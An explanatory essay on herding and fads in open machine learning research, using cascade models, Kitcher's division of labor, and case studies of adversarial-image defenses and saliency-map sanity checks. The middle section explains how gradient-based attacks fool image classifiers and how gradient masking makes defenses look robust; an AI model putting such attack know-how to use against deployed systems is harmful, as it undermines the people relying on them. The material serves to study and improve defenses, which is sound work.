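# Herding and fads in open machine learning research

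## Herding, insularity and what openness is expected to correct

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which researchers fit programs to data instead of writing the rules by hand. Much of the field works openly. Members of this open research community post their papers online, often before peer review, and many also post their code and data so that others can rerun, criticize or build on their experiments. Companies, governments and small groups also do machine learning research that they keep private, for profit or for fear of misuse.

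The usual worry about private groups is insularity, a lack of outside criticism and ideas. Their members tend to hire people who share their outlook and to argue mostly with each other. If they all overrate the same idea, they are unlikely to notice, and outsiders cannot examine the work. Publication seems the obvious remedy, since at least one of thousands of readers probably has the skill and motive to find the flaw.

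The argument is strong, but it treats two kinds of mistake as one. One kind is an error in a result, where a specific published claim is false. Suppose a group reports that its program labels 95 percent of test pictures correctly, but some of those pictures were also in the training data. Another group can download the code, remove the duplicates, get 88 percent and post the correction within a week.

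Suppose that 200 groups spend five years refining one type of program because the early results looked good, while three groups work on a rival that would have done far better with the same attention. Every paper may report true numbers. The mistake is in the shared estimate of how much each direction would yield, which no single paper contains. Exposing it would take years of work on the rival, and the estimate discourages that work. A field can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a direction that would have succeeded. Misjudged promise and false results are connected, because a false accuracy figure can raise hopes for a whole direction and a correction can lower them again. How often corrections have that effect is an empirical question.

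The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) reports that after the financial crisis, critics of academic economics argued that the profession's incentives and organization encourage herding and discourage variety in theories and models. Academic economists publish their work and criticize each other in print. This is an accusation rather than a measurement of herding, but if the critics are even partly right, secrecy is not the only cause of shared mistakes.

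### How sensible people form a wrong crowd

Herding means choosing what to work on or believe based on what others chose rather than on one's own evidence. Two economics papers from 1992 showed that even careful people who are each trying to get the right answer can herd.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, cites academics who choose a currently "hot" topic as an example of herding, and explains the mechanism with two restaurants. One hundred people arrive one after another. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private tip, all of the same quality. Ninety-nine of the tips favor B, but the one person whose tip favors A arrives first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip, finds that it cancels out her own tip for B, and goes to A because of the 51 percent. She would have chosen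 A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way. All 100 end up in A. By ignoring her own tip, the second person kept the 98 people after her from learning it. Banerjee calls this harm a "herd externality."

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the term "informational cascade". A cascade begins when a person who has seen what others did is best off copying them, regardless of her own information. The paper gives formulas for how often cascades lead people to the wrong choice.

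Suppose researchers decide in turn whether to join a new research direction. Joining and staying away are at first equally likely to be right. Each researcher has a private signal, say from a pilot experiment, that is correct two times in three. Each sees what earlier researchers chose but not their signals, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin. In this example, the direction is in fact worth joining. Anna, who decides first, follows her signal. Ben, who decides second, can infer Anna's signal from her choice, so he makes the same choice if his own signal agrees and flips a coin if it doesn't.

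| Anna's signal | Ben's signal | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| favorable | favorable | 4/9 | both join |
| favorable | unfavorable | 2/9 | Ben flips: both join (1/9) or they split (1/9) |
| unfavorable | favorable | 2/9 | Ben flips: both stay away (1/9) or they split (1/9) |
| unfavorable | unfavorable | 1/9 | both stay away |

Carla decides third. If Anna and Ben both joined, she joins even when her own signal is unfavorable. Anna's choice makes the odds 2 to 1 in favor of the direction, and Carla's unfavorable signal brings them back to even. Ben's choice then raises them to 5 to 4, because he would have joined with probability 5/6 if the direction were good and 2/3 if it were bad. Everyone after Carla faces the same calculation and also joins. If Anna and Ben both stayed away, the same reasoning in reverse leads Carla and everyone after her to stay away.

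The table therefore gives a probability of 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9 that a wrong cascade has started after only two researchers. The probability that a right one has started is 5/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases, Anna and Ben have made different choices, so Carla is in the same position as Anna was. If the process repeats until a cascade forms, the chance that it is wrong is 2/9 divided by 7/9, or 2/7. That is nearly 29 percent, whether 50 or 5,000 researchers follow. By contrast, 101 researchers who shared all their signals and went with the majority would choose wrongly about three times in 10,000.

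Herding gets worse when the first person to choose has slightly better judgment than the rest and everybody knows it. The second person then defers to the first, and so does everyone after, so all the choices rest on a single signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues, who show this, apply it to science. Few physicists can examine the evidence for every major theory, so most must rely on the judgment of others, and a theory's adoption should depend on the reputation of its early supporters.

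Crowds that form on so little evidence also dissolve easily, so the model may help explain fads, meaning rapid rises and falls of effort that the evidence doesn't account for. In one numerical example, the better option has a 5 percent chance of changing after the hundredth choice, but the crowd has a more than 9 percent chance of reversing. If choosers could see earlier signals as well as earlier choices, the chance of reversal would stay close to 5 percent.

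### What publication puts on the table

Herding depends on what people can see of each other. When they see earlier signals as well as earlier choices, even a researcher who copies others adds her own evidence to what everyone can see, and a long enough run of contrary signals eventually reverses the herd. Bikhchandani and colleagues also mention an older theory, in which people who explain their reasons to one another converge on the correct answer as long as communication is credible and costless. Publication appears to be that kind of communication.

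They also find that public information can correct a cascade. A cascade rests on the evidence of a few early choosers, no matter how many people join later, so a public signal weaker than one person's private signal can be enough to break it. If private signals are right three times in four, a line of 1,000 choosers ends up in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time. That rises to 86 percent if public signals of the same quality arrive at an average rate of one per 1,000 choosers, and to 98 percent at ten per 1,000. If public signals keep coming, the crowd eventually settles on the right choice.

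The proof of that last result assumes that the public signals are independent draws from one distribution, so that together they represent the evidence fairly. Published papers probably don't meet that assumption. A paper reports the method a group chose and the score it reached, but seldom the group's initial doubts or the versions that failed first. A group whose whole attempt failed often publishes nothing. Suppose thirty groups try a direction, five get it to work and only those five publish. Readers see five successes out of five. Outsiders can rerun all five experiments and confirm every number, and the field will still overrate the direction because the 25 failures are unpublished. To judge any actual case, we therefore need to know whether outside criticism affected the field's shared estimate of the direction or only the individual numbers.

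A good objection to relying on the cascade model here is that Anna and Ben can only join or stay away, while a research group can put one student or the entire lab on an idea. The size of that commitment reveals something about the group's private evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that with a continuum of possible actions, behavior generally converges on the correct one. Fully rational scientists who watched each other's commitments closely might therefore avoid converging on a wrong idea.

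Scientists may not be that careful, though. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010) analyses people who forget that those ahead of them were also copying. They count twenty adoptions as twenty independent pieces of evidence, even when most only repeat the first two. In its model, such people sometimes herd on wrong actions even where information is so rich that rational people never would, and they become fully confident while wrong. They can end up worse off, on average, than if they had watched nobody. A researcher who treats fifty papers on a method as fifty independent endorsements makes the same mistake.

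The models also suggest that early openness can do harm. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in line might all agree to stop the first few choosers from seeing anyone else's choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better to keep groups separate at first and combine them later, so that latecomers can draw on several cascades instead of one. They also show that a noisy public announcement before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, and they suspect that early, sketchy reports on the benefits of oat bran did this. On this view, a little insularity at the start protects the variety that outside critics later need. Network models of scientists and experiments on disclosure directly address how much to share and how early.

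### When crowding is reasonable

Many groups may work on one topic because it is good, so their number alone doesn't prove herding. Baddeley (2013), in *Herding, social influence and expert opinion*, makes a similar point about experts' beliefs. If different studies have really verified a hypothesis, experts may agree on it because it is more probable. The problem arises when experts adopt an opinion because it matches what others already thought. A count of papers can't distinguish these two situations, so one has to ask whether the groups had evidence of their own and whether they would have chosen the same direction without seeing the others.

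People may also gain directly from doing what others do. Banerjee distinguishes this from herding, and economists have studied it as network externalities. In machine learning, if most groups own the same type of chip and use the same software libraries, a method that runs well on them is cheaper to test, and each group may choose it for a sound reason of its own. Such gains can still drive a better technology out of use, but the cure would be different from the cure for herding, because more evidence about the neglected method won't help a group that can't afford to run it.

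Bikhchandani and colleagues offer a rough way to tell these cases apart. Conformity that rests on practical gains, or on penalties for dissenters, becomes more stable as more people join, while a cascade stays fragile however large it gets. A cascade is therefore a plausible explanation if modest contrary evidence changes a field's direction, but something else is probably sustaining the conformity if strong contrary evidence has little effect.

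### Rewards and the division of effort

Even a field that judged its options with perfect accuracy would have to decide how to distribute its researchers among them. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build toy models, and everyone agrees that X-rays give a single chemist the better chance. Each chemist, being rational, uses X-rays. If only model-building works for this molecule, they never find its structure.

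Kitcher writes the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it as *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the limit that this chance approaches as more people join, and *k* measures how fast it rises toward that limit. He assumes for simplicity that at most one method will work. If *N* people are divided between two methods and *p*₁ belongs to the more promising one, the best number to assign to that method is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/(2*k*). It is best to have some people on each method as long as ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*.

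In an illustrative case (the numbers are not Kitcher's), 100 chemists choose between two methods with ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, and *k* = 0.1. The best split puts about 53 chemists on the better method and 47 on the other, with an 89 percent chance of success. If everyone works on the better method, the chance is 60 percent.

Kitcher suggests that vanity could bring a community near that split without a planner. Suppose that a coveted prize goes to whoever finds the structure, and that everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. As more chemists join one method, each has a smaller chance of the prize, so at some point the neglected method offers a better chance. With the numbers above, prize-seekers settle at 68 to 32, and the community's chance of success is again about 89 percent, within a point of the best possible.

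Carla took a crowd as evidence of quality and joined it, whereas a prize-seeker takes it as competition and may leave. Open publication lets researchers see where the crowd is, so it could push them either way. Kitcher assumes that prize-seekers know the true odds of each method. He admits that this is an idealization, and it leaves out the problem of misjudged promise. Dividing labor still protects well against misjudgment. If the chemists have the two ceilings the wrong way round, the 68 to 32 split succeeds about 88 percent of the time, while a community that had put everybody on its favorite would succeed only 30 percent of the time.

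Kitcher gives a historical example of the same insurance. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move seemed to have been rigorously refuted, because geophysicists had calculated that the necessary forces would be impossibly large. A few geologists, above all Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory, and geologists later accepted that continents move. Kitcher thinks du Toit's stubbornness benefited science even if the arguments of the day made it unreasonable.

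Kitcher also argues that concentration is sometimes right, because some methods yield little until a critical mass of people works on them. If the whole community could work on one method without reaching its ceiling, everyone should work on the better one, since splitting a critical mass between two methods achieves little on either. If there are enough people to bring both methods to their ceilings, the community should divide. The desire for credit may not produce that division, because one person who moves to a method that needs thirty gains almost nothing, so a large community can stay stuck on the favorite. Kitcher suggests a little autocracy as a remedy, since a laboratory director who changes direction takes the graduate students along, and the whole group may be enough to get the neglected method going.

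Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that the priority rule benefits society by spreading researchers across programs. The rule gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. He argues that this suits science because a second success on the same problem usually adds little. Scientists weigh a program's odds of success against the credit they can expect from it, so more of them join the promising programs and some remain with the others.

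Strevens's later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), considers several causes that could leave one program with far more researchers than the optimum. If scientists share a bias toward a type of program, each newcomer to a crowded program can expect less credit, which reduces the excess but does not eliminate it. The assumption that a single winner takes all the credit is also too strong, at least in structural biology. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2020) used a public archive of protein structures to identify races and their outcomes, and found that winners get more attention than losers but not all of it. A smaller penalty for coming second gives researchers less reason to avoid a crowded problem.

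Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that credit isn't automatic. It depends on who hears of a discovery and from whom, so when two people find the same thing, the better-connected one tends to get the credit. They simulated 100 scientists divided between two programs, for which the best split is 70 to 30. The community started at that split but quickly moved away from it when newcomers considered how often people like themselves had recently received credit in each program.

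Such a departure can be nearly harmless. In Rubin and Schneider's formulas, a 70 to 30 split gives a 92 percent chance of at least one success, and putting all 100 scientists on the stronger program gives 91 percent, because enough labor makes that program almost certain to succeed. In the example with the chemists, crowding lowered the chance of success by 29 points, because the favored approach had at most a 0.6 chance of succeeding regardless of how much labor it received. Herding therefore does serious damage when the favored approach can fail however many people work on it, and a community that has misjudged its favorite will tend to underrate that possibility.

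*Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (Weisberg, 2013) examines communities whose members avoid research risks and tests incentives for risk-taking based on US National Science Foundation initiatives. Herding proved surprisingly robust, and the incentives had a small but significant effect on the community's progress.

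## Defenses against adversarial images, 2014 to 2026

Models of herding can't show how often outside criticism changes a real field's opinion of a research direction. Work on adversarial images is a good place to look for evidence, because researchers published their defenses openly and a few critics spent years retesting them. Most of the claims they retested did not hold up, which makes it possible to study how researchers responded.

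An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Adding a faint pattern that people can't see to a photograph of a cat, for instance, can make a model label it a truck. Researchers described the problem in image classifiers around 2013 and were proposing defenses by 2014.

Most studies limit how much the attacker may change an image. A pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 255, and in the most common setup the attacker may change each value by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly whatever changes the attacker makes within that limit. The usual test images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. On the public leaderboard *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, an ordinary model labels 94.78 percent of these pictures correctly but has a robust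 accuracy of zero.

### Why a weak test makes a defense look strong

Ordinary accuracy is easy to measure by running the model on a sample of pictures. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because it depends on the worst possible change to each picture, and there are too many possible changes to try them all. Trying them at random hardly helps. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure.

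Testers usually search for adversarial images by following the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. The tester changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, recomputes the gradient and repeats, often hundreds of times. Testers count the picture as a failure if the model mislabels the final version, and as robust otherwise.

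A search for an adversarial example can fail because none exists within the limit or because the search missed it. If all 100 test images have adversarial versions but the search finds only 40 of them, a paper would report a robust accuracy of 60 percent when the true figure is zero. Any robust accuracy measured by attacking a model is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower.

Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples without making the model robust. For example, a defense might round each pixel to the nearest of a few brightness levels before passing the image to the model. A tiny change in brightness then usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, because pushing enough pixels over a rounding boundary can fool the model.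 Adding randomness can have a similar effect, since the gradient differs from run to run. A long chain of computations can also mask the gradient by making it shrink to nothing or grow out of control.

Researchers can get misleading results by accident. A researcher might add a component for a plausible reason, run the standard search for adversarial images and see robust accuracy rise from 0 to 50 percent, just as it would with a real improvement. The safeguard is adaptive evaluation, in which the tester studies the defense and designs an attack for it. Carlini and colleagues think tests without this step have "very limited utility". They also want testers to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows everything about the defense except a few replaceable secrets.

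### Nine defenses from one conference

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main venues, accepted at least a dozen papers on defenses against adversarial images for 2018. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine that claimed, without mathematical proof, to resist an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. Attacks that worked around the masking defeated six completely and the seventh partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

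| Defense | Idea | Test images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | re-code each brightness value as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flag pictures that lie unusually far from their neighbors | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | crop, compress or rebuild the picture first | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switch off parts of the network at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
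| Randomization layer | resize and pad the picture at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | move the picture toward what a model of normal pictures finds likely | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | the same, with a different model of normal pictures | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | train on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | also train on adversarial examples made for an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

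The first seven rows are the defenses that relied on masking. The rows aren't comparable with each other because ImageNet consists of larger photographs and MNIST of handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify. Cascade adversarial training also faced an attacker with only half the usual room for changes. It is more useful to compare the accuracy each paper first claimed with what was left after later attacks. PixelDefend reported 46 percent, which fell to 9. Thermometer Encoding reported 50 percent for the method alone, and Athalye and colleagues reduced that to zero.

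Thermometer encoding had reportedly done even better when combined with adversarial training, reaching 80 percent accuracy on adversarial images, but a stronger attack reduced that to 30 percent. Adversarial training alone kept 47 percent. Adding the encoding had made the model less robust because the combined model had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that one.

The original results for thermometer encoding contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples built on a different model lowered the defended model's accuracy to 67 percent, while the main attack, which had full access to the defended model, lowered it only to 80 percent. An attacker who knows less shouldn't do better, so the main attack must have been failing for a reason other than the model's robustness. Athalye and colleagues list this among several signs of gradient masking. Another is an attack that still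 fails on some pictures when it may change them without limit, since such an attacker could replace the whole picture.

The two defenses that avoided masking both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the reported accuracy of either. Cascade adversarial training had reported low accuracy because its designers had tested it with a strong attack. The other adversarially trained model kept over 70 percent accuracy at the same attack limit. A reviewer who compared headline numbers in 2018 would have preferred several of the broken defenses to the cascade method.

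This process worked very well for correcting individual results. Athalye and colleagues presented their attacks at another major conference the same year and released code for the attacks and for their own versions of the defenses. Complete code was already public for four of the nine original papers, including three of the seven that relied on masking. Public code had not prevented the mistake, but it let critics test the exact defenses.

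### Thirteen more, with better tests

By February 2019, Carlini and colleagues could cite 17 papers to support the statement that critics quickly find flaws in most defenses. Their guide to testing defenses includes a checklist of common errors, and they put the guide online so that others could amend it. They also regretted that other researchers had cited one of their earlier papers to justify testing against an attacker who doesn't know the defense exists.

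Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses that came with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defenses from ICLR, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), all with source code that was public or available on request.

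All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues tested fell well short of their claims. Most added no robustness, since attacks brought their accuracy down to that of a baseline model. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of every defense beforehand, and all but one group, which never replied, acknowledged that the attacks worked. The critics selected the defenses to get one example of each kind of idea, not at random, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for all published defenses. But they reported on every defense they initially selected, so they were not picking out the failures.

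Nearly everyone was now testing adaptively, but the tests kept missing weaknesses, partly because many researchers had reused an attack from an earlier refutation. An attack adapted to the earlier defense was just another standard attack against the new one. Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques. They also faulted earlier criticism, including their own, for usually presenting only the attack that finally worked, without explaining how the critics found it or what they had tried first. Readers could copy the attack but couldn't learn the method. Research groups' failed attempts often go unpublished in the same way, and here the omission made the criticism less effective as a correction. Tramèr and colleagues responded by documenting their work on each attack, from the first reading of the paper to the end.

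Carlini's essay on the same work, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), is more pessimistic. By his count, three of the thirteen papers had no adaptive test, so "nearly all" here means ten of thirteen. He was more bothered that the defenses failed in much the same way as those of 2018, often because they made the gradient hard to follow. Their designers knew about this problem and argued at length that they had avoided it, but he writes that in every such case they had not.

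One of the thirteen defenses, published at ICLR 2020, lets only the strongest signals in each layer of the network pass through. It was designed to disrupt the gradient, two years after Athalye and colleagues had explained why that doesn't work. A late-2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard lists its robust accuracy as 18.5 percent and that of another ICLR 2020 defense as 0.26 percent.

The thirteen defenses used very different methods, including random noise, error-correcting codes, ensembles of networks and generative models. But their designers shared a belief that some added component would easily give robustness, and they habitually tested their defenses in ways that made this belief look true. Because each defense was new, each refutation could be read as applying only to that defense. Thirteen refutations at once made that reading harder to defend, although Tramèr and colleagues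 cautioned that some version of these techniques might still turn out to help.

### What the field learned

The best evidence that the field learned is its standard test. Croce and colleagues set up the RobustBench leaderboard because, despite thousands of papers on robustness, it was often unclear which methods worked. They test every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of several strong attacks. The accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, cites a large study in which AutoAttack lowered almost all of the originally published robustness figures.

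A fixed test can't adapt to each defense, so the leaderboard's admission rules exclude the most common forms of masking. A model must generally have usable gradients, give the same output every time for the same picture, and not run a search while classifying. Croce and colleagues accept that these rules exclude some legitimate ideas, but argue that defenses that break them usually only make adversarial images harder to find. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

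Robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard rose by almost 30 points over eight years, largely through adversarial training with bigger networks and more data. The adversarially trained model from ICLR 2018 scores 44 percent, three points below what Athalye and colleagues had measured. The best model in late 2020 reached 65.87 percent. In the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, the top score was still 73.71 percent, from an ICML 2024 model trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images.

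The second entry on the same list shows why the invitation to outsiders matters. It is the 2024 model with a small added component called MeanSparse. It scores 75.28 percent on AutoAttack, which would have been a new record, but an adaptive attack lowered that to 73.10 percent, slightly below the same model without the component. The results were similar on CIFAR-100, a harder set of pictures with a hundred classes. RobustBench lists the model with MeanSparse at 44.78 percent on the standard test and 42.25 percent after an adaptive one, and the model without it at 42.66 percent. These false gains were about two points, compared with as many as 50 in 2018, and the leaderboard already shows the corrections.

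Certified defenses, the other advance, come with a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter the label of a given picture. If the proof works for 40 of 100 pictures, robust accuracy is at least 40 percent no matter what attack anyone invents later. Certified defenses therefore escape the cycle of claim and refutation, because a certificate gives a lower limit on robustness, while an attack gives only an upper one. A related method, randomized smoothing, combines a model's answers on perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each picture and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. It takes a lot of computation, because the model has to run on every copy.

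Robust accuracy is a narrow goal. Croce and colleagues report that an ordinary model labels 74.4 percent of test pictures correctly in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models label only 22 to 39 percent correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers are not limited to tiny changes to each pixel, but they defend the setup by arguing that a model that can't withstand such changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. That is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't establish how many researchers should work on it.

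### Whether effort moved

Better tests would matter less if researchers kept proposing the kind of defense that fails them. In 2024, *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* proposed a defense that combines many noisy, resized copies of a picture with predictions from several layers of the network. The defense needed no adversarial training and ran quickly. Its supporters also had a new argument that attacking the model produced changes that looked like the target class, so an attack toward "cat" drew something like a cat. Earlier robust models had shown the same property.

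Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the defense using its designers' released code. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 62 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, but adaptive attacks reduced these figures to 11 and 14 percent. Each sample had only 100 images, but the drop far exceeds the statistical uncertainty of two or three points. The designers had reported somewhat higher figures for larger models, some of them also adversarially trained, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't test these because the designers had not released the models or the training code.

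According to Zhang and colleagues, the defense mostly combined and extended ideas that hadn't worked before. Two existing checks would have exposed the problem. The first, a plot of the model's error around a test image, showed the jagged surface typical of masking. In the second, the tester alters the model so that every image is certain to have an adversarial version, then runs the original attack. The attack should always succeed, but it succeeded only 60 percent of the time.

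The first version of the critics' report had its own error, a bug that let the attack change pixels by up to ten times the permitted amount. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug, and the critics corrected their figures and thanked him. The corrected report also includes results from a second group that had independently evaluated the defense at the same time. Open publication worked well here, exposing a false claim about the defense and then one about the attack.

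Carlini broke another defense, Sabre, in the same year. Gwern's *'adversarial examples' directory* lists his 2024 paper on it under the subtitle "Fixing 1 Line of Code Breaks Sabre", which attributes the failure to a bug rather than a clever form of masking. Researchers have repeated the broader mistake with language models by publishing weakly tested defenses.

The number of papers is a cruder measure of where effort went. A reading list that Carlini (2018) last updated in November 2019 links to his collection of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. The collection had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. It had grown by an average of about 180 papers a month over nearly six years. A research group at the university has continued the list with a program trained on the original entries to identify relevant papers. By 1 September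 2026, the group had counted another 2,806 papers in under a year, or about 244 a month.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The program includes any paper it rates at least 40 percent likely to belong, and its recent selections include many on language models and on attackers who tamper with training data. Neither list separates defenses from attacks, or adversarial training from the kind of added component that keeps failing. So the counts can't show whether researchers abandoned that kind of component, but they do show that a decade of refutations didn't drive people away from the subject as a whole.

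Defending against adversarial images remains an important unsolved problem, which can justify having many researchers work on it. The best model still fails on more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack, and Carlini wrote in his essay that he believed in the research direction. The narrower evidence for a lasting misjudgment is that competent researchers kept submitting defenses of a kind with a very poor record, and top conferences kept accepting them.

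Carlini offers three explanations. First, testing a defense properly is hard, especially for people without a background in security. Second, qualified reviewers are scarce, and each major conference was receiving between 50 and 100 defense papers. If a conference gets 75, and each has a 5 percent chance of being assigned reviewers who can't judge its tests, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one will get such reviewers, and on average almost four will. Third, someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish, so a thorough test can only hurt them. He doesn't accuse anyone of deliberate sloppiness, since people have limited time and nobody required the extra work.

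He adds that reviewers tended to reject papers that claimed protection only in restricted circumstances. The published papers claimed strong, general protection, and those claims were the most likely to be wrong. The literature therefore made easy, general robustness look closer than it was, even to someone who read all of it. Kitcher's hope that researchers would leave a crowded method because its prize was harder to win doesn't work well here either, because researchers weren't sharing a single prize. Each new defense could earn its own publication, whatever had happened to the last one.

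Finding the errors also depended on a few people. Carlini is an author of at least seven of the 17 refutations in the 2019 guide, and of the 2018, 2020 and 2024 studies. Openness let anyone check the defenses, but checking took skill and time. Carlini and three colleagues spent two months on the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study, much less time than it took to build them but far more than a reviewer can spend.

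### The method that researchers had dismissed

Adversarial training is the only approach that has held up without a proof, and its history complicates any advice to drop ideas that fail. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers had tried it earlier and "incorrectly dismissed" it. The same happened with a faster version. If that's right, the field was too hopeful about added components and, in the same decade, too pessimistic about the method that now leads the table.

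In adversarial training, the designer looks for network parameters θ that make the following quantity as small as possible:

E [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here *x* is a training picture, *y* its correct label, δ the attacker's change, ε the limit on that change for each pixel, ℓ the model's error, and E the average over the training pictures. For each picture, the designer searches for the change that causes the most error, then adjusts the network to reduce its error on the changed picture. Testers use the same kind of search as this inner one, and the strength of the attack it finds limits how well the training works.

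That dependence suggests how a good method could have looked bad. If the search used in training is weak, the network learns to resist weak attacks but fails when tested with a strong one. This happened to thermometer encoding with adversarial training in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in several later combinations. Someone who had seen only such a version could reasonably conclude that adversarial training doesn't work. A weak search can also make a useless defense look strong when it is used for testing.

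There were other fair reasons to doubt adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues found the method sound, but noted that other researchers had struggled to make it work on large photographs and that training against one type of change gave only limited protection against other types. The idea goes back to 2014, and the version that survived their tests appeared at ICLR 2018. By late 2020, RobustBench listed the faster version at 43.21 percent robust accuracy, within a percentage point of the 2018 model, though it used a smaller network.

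Zhang and colleagues conclude that it's fine to return to failed ideas, but that a new defense without a proof now needs strong evidence to be believed. That rule is sensible for judging a finished defense but less helpful for choosing what to work on. In 2016 the record would have looked discouraging for adversarial training and for most of its rivals, and a broken version of an idea is only weak evidence about a better version that nobody has built.

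## Heatmaps and attention weights as explanations

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs. In the 2010s, a popular approach was to color the parts of an input that seemed to matter most. The simplest way to do this for an image classifier uses the same gradient that attackers follow to fool it. Critics tested these heatmaps in public, as Carlini and others had tested defenses. They questioned the interpretation that many papers gave the heatmaps, which were calculated correctly and involved no inflated accuracy figures.

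### How a saliency map works

An image classifier computes a score for each label. To make a saliency map for "junco", a small bird, a researcher calculates the gradient of the junco score with respect to the pixels and colors the pixels that affect the score most. Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with brightness *a* and *b*, and the score is 3*a* + 0.5*b*. The gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so the map highlights the first.

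Another method multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 10, the first pixel now gets 3 and the second gets 5, so the map highlights the second. Neither map is wrong, because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, while the product measures how much the pixel adds to the score.

Researchers proposed many more methods, often guided by how good the pictures looked, according to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Grad-CAM, one of the most popular, uses the gradient at a late layer of the network, where each position stands for a large patch of the picture, and produces a soft colored blob over a region. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, attributes its frequent use to how easy it is to visualize. Researchers can also apply it without changing the model, as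 *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* points out. A paper could therefore add a convincing figure with almost no extra work.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Nobody knows the correct map for a given picture, so Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps change when they should. In their weight test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and made the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the original map explained what the trained network had learned, the new one should look very different. On Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, they randomized the weights in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output.

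In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten zero might be labeled "seven", and trained new networks on them. The networks got more than 95 percent of their training pictures right by memorizing them, but did no better than guessing on new ones. A map that reflects the relationship between pictures and labels should change in this test too. In their medical example, if a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

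| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | measures the score's sensitivity to each pixel | passed: the map changed in both tests |
| Grad-CAM | uses the gradient at a late layer | passed: the map changed in both tests |
| Guided BackProp | follows the gradient back through the network, dropping negative values on the way | failed: no change with random weights |
| Guided Grad-CAM | multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided BackProp | failed: no change with random weights |
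| Gradient × input | multiplies the gradient by the picture | mixed: looked similar, but the signs changed |
| Integrated gradients | adds up gradients as the picture fades in from a blank one, then multiplies by the picture | mixed: looked similar, but the signs changed |

The results were mixed because both methods multiply by the picture, so the outline of the bird survives whatever the gradient is. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the product still showed the structure of the input. On handwritten digits the background is zero, so the product is zero there too and the digit always stands out. A rank correlation that accounted for sign fell to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began, but an analyst looking at the pictures could easily have missed the difference.

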